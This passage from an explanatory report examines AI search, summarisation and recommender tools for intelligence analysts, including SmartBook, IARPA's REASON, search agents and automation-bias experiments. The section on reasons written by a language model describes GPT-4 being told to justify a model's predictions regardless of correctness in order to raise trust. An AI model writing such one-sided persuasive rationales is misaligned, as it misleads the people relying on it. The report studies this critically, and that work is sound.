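The answer to the same question may also change from one day to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot which military materials would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot also suggested field exercises and virtual-reality simulations. Two analysts who ask the same question about Maren may therefore get drafts that differ for reasons unrelated to Arvenia. Copilot did well, however, when they gave it a handbook and a mission report to summarise.

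### How often citations are right

Public tests of AI search tools in 2025 found high error rates. In March, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The failures are striking because the researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, though this selection also biases any comparison in Google's favour.

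The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on answering questions about the news, which is closer to an analyst's task. For a report published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the rates are probably out of date. These consumer products also searched the open web, whereas an intelligence staff can restrict its system to a checked collection.

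Sofia Spatharioti and three colleagues at Microsoft Research randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either an LLM-based search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the LLM-based tool finished faster and used fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the LLM's information was right, but they tended to accept its mistakes when it was wrong. Comparing products is much easier than assessing Arvenia's intentions, because the right answer is in a specification sheet. The experiment therefore suggests that LLM search saves time on simple questions, but it does not show whether it helps with a requirement such as the one about Maren.

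The time saved also depends on how much checking the analyst does. If a draft has 12 citations and she spends two minutes on each, checking takes 24 minutes, compared with 100 minutes to read the top 50 articles. But she will see at most 12 relevant articles instead of 40.

### SmartBook

SmartBook is the best-documented system of this kind for intelligence analysts. It drafts situation reports, which describe the state of a crisis and what may happen next. Gangi Reddy and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, built it with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and tested it mainly on news about the war in Ukraine.

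The software divides the news into two-week periods and groups similar news summaries into events, each of which becomes a chapter. A language model writes a short heading for the chapter, and the software uses that heading to search Google News for more articles. GPT-4 then reads the articles in the group and writes "strategic questions" about the event, such as what motivated an attack. For each question, one model extracts sentences that may answer it and another scores them from 0 to 1. GPT-4 then uses the five best sentences and their surrounding text to write a summary with citations. The analyst can choose a summary of two or three sentences, four to six sentences, or two paragraphs, and can trace its claims back to the articles.

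SmartBook starts from the news rather than from the decision a military staff has to make. If the defence minister's visit dominates the news, SmartBook would create a chapter about the visit, search for more articles about it and generate questions about the minister's motives. Nothing in this process would prompt a question about the railway. A staff could avoid this by replacing the generated questions with its own SIRs, though Gangi Reddy and colleagues didn't test that.

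#### What the analysts thought

Ten people with military experience of writing intelligence reports helped design the system and then tried it. Before they used it, nine said that AI should enhance their abilities, and eight judged machines by much the same standards as colleagues. Four wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the structure of the narrative, while six preferred to review the output as they would a junior colleague's work.

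After using SmartBook, eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. All ten agreed that it would help analysts to write situation reports. At first they checked the sources closely, but they did so less as they became familiar with the system. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, and three thought further research necessary.

Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also tried it. They mostly read the summaries, and considered the sources important but secondary to getting the information quickly in the right format. If commanders do the same, they are unlikely to catch an error that the analyst misses.

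These are the participants' opinions about a demonstration in which they explored topics of their own choice and had no report to deliver. The study doesn't compare their accuracy or speed with and without SmartBook.

#### How good the summaries were

Gangi Reddy and colleagues also compared SmartBook with two simpler methods on 50 questions. One gave whole news articles to an LLM, and the other combined an LLM with web search. All three used GPT-3.5 for this test. Evaluators scored the summaries from 1 to 5.

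| Method | Coherence | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM given whole articles | 4.39 | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| LLM with web search | 4.44 | 4.07 | 3.83 |
| SmartBook | 4.56 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

SmartBook's advantage is modest but consistent, which suggests that it is worth extracting the relevant claims before writing. However, the evaluators were students with experience in language technology, so "usefulness" here means what students think an analyst would find useful. Current models also handle long articles far better than GPT-3.5, so the advantage may now be smaller.

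The citation results are less encouraging. Almost every sentence (97%) had a citation. A separate language model then tested whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence (citation recall) and whether each citation was relevant (citation precision). These measures concern sentences and their sources, unlike the precision and recall of a ranked list. Precision was 64.7%. Recall was 69.2%, so roughly three sentences in ten lacked full support. If such failures were independent, only about one five-sentence summary in six would have full support throughout.

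An unsupported sentence may still be true, and the model that did the testing also makes mistakes. Even so, there is a wide gap between these figures and the analysts' opinion, since eight in ten called the information accurate and reliable. Readers seem to judge a summary by whether it is plausible and has references, and almost all of SmartBook's sentences had references.

In the final test, an analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% unchanged and mostly added text to the rest, with insertions of 49.6% and deletions of 2.3%. By the analyst's classification, more than half of the summaries lacked important information, 18.6% contained something inaccurate and 14.6% contained something irrelevant.

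Gangi Reddy and colleagues treat the low rate of deletion as a sign that SmartBook produces a good first draft, which is fair. They also suggest that summaries were incomplete because SmartBook is cautious about going beyond the evidence. This argument is weaker, because the analyst counted a summary as incomplete when it left out important information from the passages the LLM had been given. Including that information would not have gone beyond the evidence. The test also could not show what the search had missed. For example, an editor who sees five passages about the port can improve a summary of them without learning that there was also material about the railway.

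### Daily reports tailored to the analyst

SmartBook produces the same report for everyone. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, at North Carolina State University, has set its eight-week summer conference the goal of generating a "tailored daily report" (TLDR) for each analyst. Such a report would combine a recommender with a summariser.

*Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) reports work on this problem from the first conference, in 2022. The researchers interviewed intelligence analysts rather than building a summariser. They asked what information reaches analysts, who sends it, what analysts pass on, and how they work out what a customer wants when the request doesn't state it. They chose these interviews because earlier research had concentrated on how individuals reason and had often used stand-ins for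 real analysts.

Their preliminary finding is that information moves through informal channels as well as official ones, and often follows professional networks, because the community is small and its members specialise. This limits what any generated report can contain. The cancelled festival was important because of the strength of the ramp at Quay 4, which an analyst might learn about from a colleague who once served at Maren. A daily report drawn from documents would summarise the festival story as local news, if it included it at all.

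Tailored summaries are also subject to the feedback loop described in the previous section. If the software uses an analyst's past clicks to choose what to summarise, a subject it stops selecting disappears from the report entirely, and she has no lower-ranked items to scroll down to.

### REASON: comments on the analyst's own draft

In the REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, the analyst writes the draft and the software comments on it. The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, told DefenseScoop that the comments would suggest additional evidence and identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. On its *REASON* page, IARPA compares the technology to a grammar checker and says it will not write complete reports.

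Suppose the Maren analyst writes that Arvenia is probably preparing the port for missile units, and cites the closed quay. A system like REASON might point her to the army newspaper's report of an exercise elsewhere and note that repairs would explain the closure equally well. She would have formed a judgement before seeing these suggestions, and she would still write every sentence herself, so an unsupported claim from the software could enter the report only if she accepted it.

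The design can still suggest only evidence that its search finds, and it helps only if analysts are willing to use what it suggests. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) justifies the programme with the case of "Curveball", the source who fabricated most of the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. But IARPA notes in the same passage that contrary evidence "was discounted or ignored", so finding more of it would not have been enough. A tool for that problem would have to make contrary evidence harder to dismiss. A grammar checker is not an encouraging model for this, because people often dismiss its suggestions.

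IARPA planned to work on the technology for nearly four years and to have an independent team test whether it improved reports. Rieber was optimistic, though IARPA acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work may run into 2027. As of October 2026, IARPA does not appear to have published any test results.

Computer security research offers one way to run such a test. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) planted defects in security analysts' reports and checked whether an LLM's comments identified them. One method was to remove words such as "because" and "therefore", or make them vague, so that a report still sounded conclusive but no longer justified its conclusion. An intelligence staff could do the same with old reports, for example by deleting the reason why a closed quay points to missile units and checking whether the software flags the gap.

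### Search agents

A search agent chooses its own steps, whereas the systems above all follow a sequence fixed by a designer. Given the question about Maren, the LLM writes a query, runs it and uses the results to write the next query, repeating this until it produces a final answer. Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which alternates between a written reasoning step and an action such as a search.

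An agent can follow up a lead that no one anticipated. If it finds the haulage firm's name in a permit, it can search for the firm's other contracts, which a fixed query could not do. IARPA wants this flexibility for its COSMIC programme, which Smith (2026) describes in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*. COSMIC would combine commercial satellite data with open-source information about locations, and use an agent to answer intelligence questions from the combined data.

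The same flexibility means that an early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose the agent's first search finds the notice about Quay 4 and an old tender for repairs to the harbour wall. Its next two queries are about repairs. It finds several articles about maintenance at the port and concludes that the closure is routine. This resembles the feedback loop between a recommender and its user, except that it takes a few minutes and happens before the analyst sees anything.

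Errors also accumulate over a long run. If an agent had a 96% chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, it would get all ten steps of a search right only 66% of the time. A good agent would do better than this, because agents can recover from some mistakes by checking their work. But an agent still needs to be much more reliable at each step than a system that does only one thing.

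The analyst may also never learn where the agent stopped. An agent stops when the LLM judges that it has enough material, or when it reaches a limit on searches, time or cost, and the final text can read the same in both cases. If the agent ran six searches and opened the first ten results of each, it processed at most 60 of the week's 10,000 articles. "No evidence of military movement by rail" might then mean that the agent searched for such movement and found nothing, or that it never searched for the railway. With a ranked list, the analyst knows that she stopped at number 50 and that the list continues. To know as much about an agent, she would need a log of its queries, the results it opened and the reason it stopped.

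#### What researchers have measured

A survey of 74 studies, completed by Palmieri and colleagues in July 2026, found that researchers have built many such systems for open-source intelligence but tested few of them properly. More than 20 of the studies name hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported output, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced such output.

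That system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a purpose-built collection of documents. It had a hallucination rate of 4%, factual accuracy of 92% and citation accuracy of 96%, but failed to complete 11% of its tasks. These results are far better than SmartBook's, but the comparison isn't reliable because the tests used different definitions and material. The dataset was also carefully selected and private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Palmieri and colleagues regard 4% as the best hallucination rate that such a system might achieve in favourable conditions.

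Agents have had even less scrutiny. According to the survey, researchers have tested them only on material assumed to be genuine, although intelligence staff have to expect planted stories. Most of the work covers collecting and analysing information, and very little covers verifying it or reporting it to a decision-maker. The test by Chen and colleagues, based on real threat-intelligence work, went beyond sorting articles to deeper searches and report writing. None of the models met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex threat actors.

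Some systems check their own output. Verify-and-Edit, for example, compares each claim in an LLM's chain of reasoning with outside evidence and revises the claims that fail. It improved the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5% on one set of general-knowledge questions and 5.9% on another. These gains are useful but small, and the check relies on another search, which can miss the same articles as the first.

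Palmieri and colleagues also discuss a proposal to pause an agent at fixed points so that a person can confirm or overrule what it has done. The Maren analyst could then ask about the railway before the agent finished. Pausing would work only if she understood how agents fail, and one study in the survey found that experienced threat-intelligence professionals had a median familiarity with LLMs of 2 out of 5.

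### What the agencies say they use

Most public information about present use comes from officials' remarks at conferences and on webinars. They describe plans more often than results.

Eric Miller, senior adviser for open-source intelligence at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said in July 2026 that the agency was trying to use AI to sift through "tens of thousands of pieces of data or tens of millions" (Edwards, 2026, *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*). He added that the agency would also need to automate the release of reports because it would be producing more of them.

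In August the DIA was partway through a 90-day effort to build an AI platform for the whole agency. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO*, the platform will include retrieval-augmented generation for internal information and a gateway called ChatDIA for managing AI tools. The agency is also updating ChatDIA to support agents. It intends to connect the agents to older databases before giving them particular missions, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, said he thought the whole government was at a very early stage.

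Kinney also said the agency had held back from adopting some models because it was difficult to explain how they reach their answers. He cited two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ICD 203 on analytic standards and ICD 206 on sourcing, and insisted that analysts must be able to explain where information came from and how the model derived its answer. Accurate citations can show where information came from. It is much harder to explain how the model derived its answer, because an LLM's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not describe what produced it.

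On the same panel, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, argued that automation was "the only way forward". He said American forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days during operations against Iran, too many for analysts to keep up to date by hand. His argument is strongest for updating thousands of similar records, and weaker for a question like the one about Maren, which a commander asks once and whose answer the staff can spend a few hours checking.

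The CIA says it has gone further. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes him as expecting "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The CIA also tested 300 AI projects in a year. Neither account gives the subject of the automated report or any measure of its accuracy.

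Public statements from other agencies are vaguer. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency expects AI to work "much faster" on tasks that now take days or weeks, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. In September 2024, the heads of Britain's MI6 and the CIA wrote in the *Financial Times* that both services were using generative AI, including for summaries.

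Companies that sell these systems make similar claims about speed. Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence says that CIA analysts already triage information faster with AI, but ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* gives no figure or evidence for this. His warning about lost context is more useful. When an analyst pastes only part of a report into an AI tool, the colleague who reviews the summary does not know what she left out.

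There may be official evaluations that outsiders can't read. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general examined how defence intelligence agencies use human language technology, and classified the report. In July 2026 the inspector general's office began checking which recommendations from that evaluation and several others on AI were still open.

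## Relying too much or too little on what is shown

Even when relevant articles reach the analyst, she may reject some of them and accept irrelevant ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Suppose the Maren analyst's list has 200 articles, of which 60 are relevant and 140 are not. She keeps 50 of the relevant articles and 35 of the irrelevant ones.

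- Over-reliance: 35 ÷ 140 = 25%
- Under-reliance: 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17%

The list held 60 of the week's 100 relevant articles, a recall of 60%. The analyst rejected ten of those 60, so the recall of analyst and software together fell to 50%. Precision rose from 30% to 59%, because 50 of the 85 articles she kept were relevant. Whether the higher precision is worth the lower recall depends on which ten relevant articles she rejected.

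Somebody has to judge all 200 articles to produce these figures, and the judgements can change, as they did with the cancelled festival. A figure of 25% doesn't show that the software caused the mistakes, since she might have kept the same 35 articles if she had found them in a newspaper. Researchers separate the software's influence from a person's own judgement by comparing people who have its advice with people who don't, or by recording each person's answer before and after the advice.

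### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Organisations that buy such software often worry that analysts won't trust it. But if the Maren analyst simply becomes readier to accept what the list offers, she will reject fewer relevant articles and keep more irrelevant ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, gives an idea of how many. It assumes that each article makes a stronger or weaker impression of relevance, that the impressions from relevant and irrelevant articles form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that she keeps everything above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves measures how well she can tell the articles apart:

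d′ = z(50 ÷ 60) + z(105 ÷ 140) ≈ 0.97 + 0.67 = 1.64

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and 105 is the number of irrelevant articles she correctly rejected. In the table, d′ stays at 1.64 and only the threshold changes.

| Analyst | Relevant kept | Irrelevant kept | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 30 of 60 | 7 of 140 | 50% | 5% | 30% | 81% |
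| As in the example | 50 of 60 | 35 of 140 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| Trusting | 57 of 60 | 70 of 140 | 5% | 50% | 57% | 45% |

If the analyst trusts the system more, she picks up seven more relevant articles and 35 more irrelevant ones. A staff might accept the extra irrelevant articles in order to miss fewer relevant ones, but she is no better at telling the two apart.

People have died both when operators relied too much on automated systems and when they relied too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those accidents more likely. The opposite mistake occurred in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.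 According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

The better goal is calibrated trust. Dorton (2022) writes in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that users should base their trust on how fit the AI is for the task in its context. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that "trust in AI" varies across systems, individuals and contexts. The trust a system deserves can vary even within one list. In the Maren example, 80% of the top 50 articles are relevant, but only 20 of the next 150 (13%) are. An analyst who trusts the whole list equally will trust the top 50 too little, the rest too much, or both.

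An analyst can't tell from calibration alone which articles to keep. If she knows that 13% of a group is relevant, she knows to read it closely, but she still has to find the relevant articles. To accept fewer bad recommendations and also reject fewer good ones, she needs to get better at telling them apart.

Asking analysts how much they rely on a system is also a poor way to find out. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes experiments for the US National Intelligence University in which people counted features in images and documents with an AI's suggested answer beside them. People who received more explanation said they relied on the AI more, but their answers showed that they didn't. An intelligence staff should therefore count how often analysts accept and reject the system's recommendations.

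### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong prompt. The Maren analyst makes a commission error if she keeps an opinion column with no useful information because the software ranked it third. Suppose the software also highlights the articles it rates most urgent. She makes an omission error if she skips the on-screen notice about Quay 4 because it is not highlighted. Omission errors also occur when an article never reaches the list.

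In a classic 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Giving an analyst a link to the original article may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors, because the participants also had the correct information in front of them.

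#### Aircraft identification by the public

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

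People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

The curve measures influence, not over-reliance, because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. A fall to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people ignored good advice as well as bad. But another result supports the researchers' view. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of causing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

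Most participants also had good reason to accept help. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and they had no indication that the advice was itself no better than guessing.

#### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After they adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

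The study tentatively attributes the difference to military education and training in AI, but it can't rule out other explanations. The cadets took the test three years later, attended the same selective academy and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of this difference in skill.

The study also reports that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This looks like severe under-reliance, but the published totals give reason to doubt it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, although the AI should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of them. It therefore seems to count as rejections the rounds in which the cadet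 was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If so, the rates of following wrong advice are also too low, because participants who had already made the AI's mistake couldn't switch to it. Correcting this would probably widen the gap between the groups, since the public made more mistakes.

Researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with a "tested" adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparable public sample. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, and it was sensible given what they had been told, but the label was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment. A "high confidence" badge on an article may likewise sway trained people more than untrained ones, whether or not it reflects the software's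 accuracy.

### Pilots and the airport at Hanover

Professionals doing a familiar job are a better comparison for analysts. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them emergencies in which they had to choose another airport. Eight pilots had a tablet with a table of the runways, weather and fuel at each airport. Another eight had the same table with up to three recommended airports marked. The remaining 16 had versions that offered hints during normal flight, and only some of these versions recommended airports in an emergency.

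In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the software did not account for air traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also be diverting to Hanover. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. Four other pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand raised the problem without prompting, and the researchers told all participants that the AI used only the information in the table.

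Six of the eight pilots given AI recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. The other two pilots given recommendations did consider traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. The estimated increase in risk is sixfold, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a very large increase. The study's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.02. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that recommendations help, gives about 0.04. The study included three such comparisons with the group that had no AI, and neither p-value would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. This is reasonable evidence that recommendations can mislead professionals,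 but it gives a poor estimate of how often they do.

The same thing could easily happen with a list of articles. If the top item is a report of a launcher on the coast road, the analyst may keep it without noticing that it describes last year's exercise. She would have checked the date if she had found the article herself.

### What makes these errors more likely

The experiments give less support than one might expect for time pressure, the most obvious cause of over-reliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so time pressure may not explain the difference. Among the pilots, over-reliance appeared in the scenario that involved no hurry. In the urgent scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca,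 which the software recommended, but so did seven of the eight who had no AI. Reading 200 articles properly takes the Maren analyst six hours and 40 minutes, so with a briefing that afternoon she will have to rely on the ranking for most of them. That can be a sensible use of limited time, but it becomes over-reliance when she treats the articles she skimmed as if she had checked them.

People tend to become less vigilant when a system is usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But a higher rate of over-reliance doesn't always mean more mistakes. Suppose a better recommender shows the Maren analyst 100 articles, of which only ten are irrelevant, and she is so used to good lists that she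 accepts eight of the ten. Her over-reliance has risen from 25% to 80%, but she keeps eight irrelevant articles instead of 35. It is reasonable for her to check less when fewer articles are irrelevant, but it becomes dangerous if the system gets worse, for instance after a change of subject, and she has lost the habit of checking.

Analysts also judge articles by whatever is quickest to see. Participants in the ALFRED studies described accepting articles on the title alone, and analysts may also accept articles because they recognise the newspaper. The nearest experimental evidence comes from the pilot study, whose software marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Several pilots said the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover instead. Half of the pilots who saw the coloured hints but no recommendations chose Hanover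 without considering traffic.

The format of a recommendation can affect whether people accept it. Hood asked people to play film executives who decided which films to produce, and gave some of them advance tips that made them feel like experts. An AI then recommended films either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage. People who didn't feel like experts accepted more recommendations when the format differed from the one they had practised with. The task had no right answers, so we can't tell whether accepting more recommendations was a mistake. But the result suggests that redesigning a screen could change what new analysts accept, even if the ranking stays the same.

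A visible mistake can have the opposite effect. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than a person. For the Maren analyst, the mistake might be a seafood recipe in third place. The recipe is absurd and memorable, but she loses only two seconds to it. A report of last year's exercise is much more harmful, but it looks sensible, so it probably won't reduce her trust at all. If her trust depends on how absurd the mistakes look, it will be a poor guide to how well the system performs.

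### When a language model argues for the recommendation

An LLM can write a reason beside each recommendation. The reason might help the analyst check the recommendation, or only make it more convincing. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such reasons on people recruited online. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model gave them a prediction, which was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 described how each fact, such as the person's education or the criminal charge, might have led to the prediction.

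Some participants saw these reasons one at a time and others saw them all at once. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. A later version, in which software selected the reasons most likely to help, reduced over-reliance.

The instructions to GPT-4 probably explain much of the disappointing first result. The researchers asked it to explain how the facts supported the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, and told it that the study was "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". GPT-4 had no access to the model's calculations, so its reasons were more like arguments for the prediction than an explanation of how the model reached it. GPT-4 is old, but a newer model would follow the same instruction at least as well.

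Reasons of this kind would be a particular problem for intelligence recommenders, because almost any article about Arvenia could be connected to missiles somehow. An LLM told to explain why a football report matters could say that large crowds would hide troop movements near the port. The analyst would learn more if the LLM also had to give the best reason for rejecting the article.

### How intelligence professionals gain and lose trust

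Dorton collected 30 incidents in which people from across the US military and intelligence agencies had gained or lost trust in an AI system they used in real intelligence work. The most common factors were how well the AI performed and how well people could understand it, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Dorton also found 27 cases in which other people had affected a user's trust, which researchers usually treat as a matter between one user and one system.

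Seventeen of these cases concerned what happened before the participant used the system. In ten, trust depended on whether working analysts or other experts had helped to develop the system. In the other seven, trust depended on who had prepared the data. One participant lost trust after learning that inexperienced analysts had labelled the training examples and had not been allowed to answer "I don't know". That is a good reason for doubt, because if the Maren software had learned from labels made in the same way, some of its confident rankings would be based on guesses.

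Colleagues also affected trust while the system was in use. In four cases, people outside the system confirmed or disputed its output. One participant came to trust the AI more when another intelligence unit confirmed a threat it had identified. That confirmation was a good reason for more trust only if the other unit had reached its conclusion independently.

Two participants lost trust in the AI because their colleagues could no longer spot its mistakes. Both thought relying on the system had stopped people from learning the subject. Another participant trusted a system more because a technician across the hallway could fix it quickly. Quick repairs make a system more useful but don't make its next recommendation more likely to be right.

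The last three cases arose after the AI had produced its output. In one, a careful analysis took a month or longer, and by then people had settled on the AI's early answer. The analysts had to tell them that their superiors had the wrong figure. Readers who had never used the system had come to rely on it too much, which made the analysts' better answer less welcome.

Unlike the experiments, these accounts describe real work, but they can't show how common each influence is because the participants chose which incidents to recall. The study didn't check whether the AI had deserved the trust it gained or lost, and Dorton concedes that some cases might not be about trust at all. For example, a user who hears that the training data are bad has simply learned something about the AI's performance.

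### How far the findings apply to trained analysts

No published experiment appears to have measured over-reliance and under-reliance among working intelligence analysts as they choose articles. The evidence comes from members of the public, cadets, pilots and analysts recalling past experience, and each group differs from the Maren analyst in important ways.

The survey of 9,000 adults is the weakest guide to how often an analyst would go wrong. Its participants had seconds to perform a task they could barely do, whereas an analyst has learned to question sources and can open an article, compare it with others and come back to it. The cadets' results are consistent with the idea that skill and training reduce over-reliance, but the cadets were students with an average age of 23 and had no long experience of any particular system.

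Other differences could make analysts more vulnerable. A 12-minute experiment can't show what happens to vigilance after a year of mostly good lists. A cadet could check an aircraft's tail, but an analyst may never discover that she was wrong about an article. She also makes hundreds of small decisions a week, and few feel important enough to check carefully.

The pilots are the closest match to analysts, though there were few of them. They had a median of 2,500 flying hours and a structured method for making decisions, yet most of those who received recommendations overlooked a factor that the software had left out. It would be surprising if analysts never did the same. The pilots' results don't show how often analysts would do it, because choosing one airport in an emergency is very different from sorting 200 articles. The 25% and 17% in the Maren example are invented, and no experiment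 described here can supply the real figures. A staff would have to measure them on its own lists, which is possible because somebody can go back and read all 200 articles.

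## Relevant material that is never shown

The analyst can reject a bad article on the Maren list, but she doesn't notice when the list leaves out a good one. Her 200 articles include 60 of the week's 100 relevant ones, so even if she read all 200, she would miss the 40 that are among the other 9,800.

To put a useful limit on how many relevant articles a system has missed, somebody has to read some of the articles it didn't show. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that judging only the items shown can't provide such a limit. Suppose the analyst has judged all 200 articles on her list correctly. Her judgements would be the same whether none or all of the other 9,800 were relevant. Any method that uses only those judgements would therefore give the same answer in both cases, and to be safe it would have to allow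 for 9,800 misses.

### Where an article can be lost

An article can fail to reach the analyst because nobody collected it, because the search didn't match it to the requirement, or because the ranking put it too low. Each cause has a different remedy, so it matters which one occurred.

Collection fails if the residents of Maren discuss the night convoys only in a closed messaging group, or if someone posts a video of a launcher and deletes it before the software's daily visit to the site. It also fails if the only account is in a regional language that the staff never arranged to cover. Recall doesn't reflect these failures, because it measures only the share of relevant material in the collection that appears on the list. If closed groups held another 20 relevant posts, the list would contain only half of all the relevant material, but its recall would still be 60%.

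A staff's existing beliefs can affect what it collects. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* cites a warning by Richards Heuer, who devised a method for comparing rival hypotheses. If analysts reject a hypothesis early because it is unproven but not disproved, they stop looking for evidence that might support it. For example, a staff that has dismissed the idea that the missile units are busy elsewhere is unlikely to add other districts' army newspapers to its sources.

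Matching fails when an article is in the collection but neither its words nor its embedding connects it to the requirement. The system could miss the notice about Quay 4 this way, or anything in a language that the embedding model handles badly.

Ranking fails when the software finds a relevant article but ranks it too low to be shown. The analyst's own past clicks may have pushed it down. If the list stops at 200, a slightly longer one would include an article ranked 201st, but she wouldn't have time to read one long enough to include an article ranked 4,000th.

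If a missed article turns up later, perhaps in another unit's report, the staff can trace where the system lost it. They check first whether the article is in the collection, then whether it matched the search, and then how high it ranked. A few dozen traces would show where most losses occur, although only among the misses that somebody eventually found.

### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

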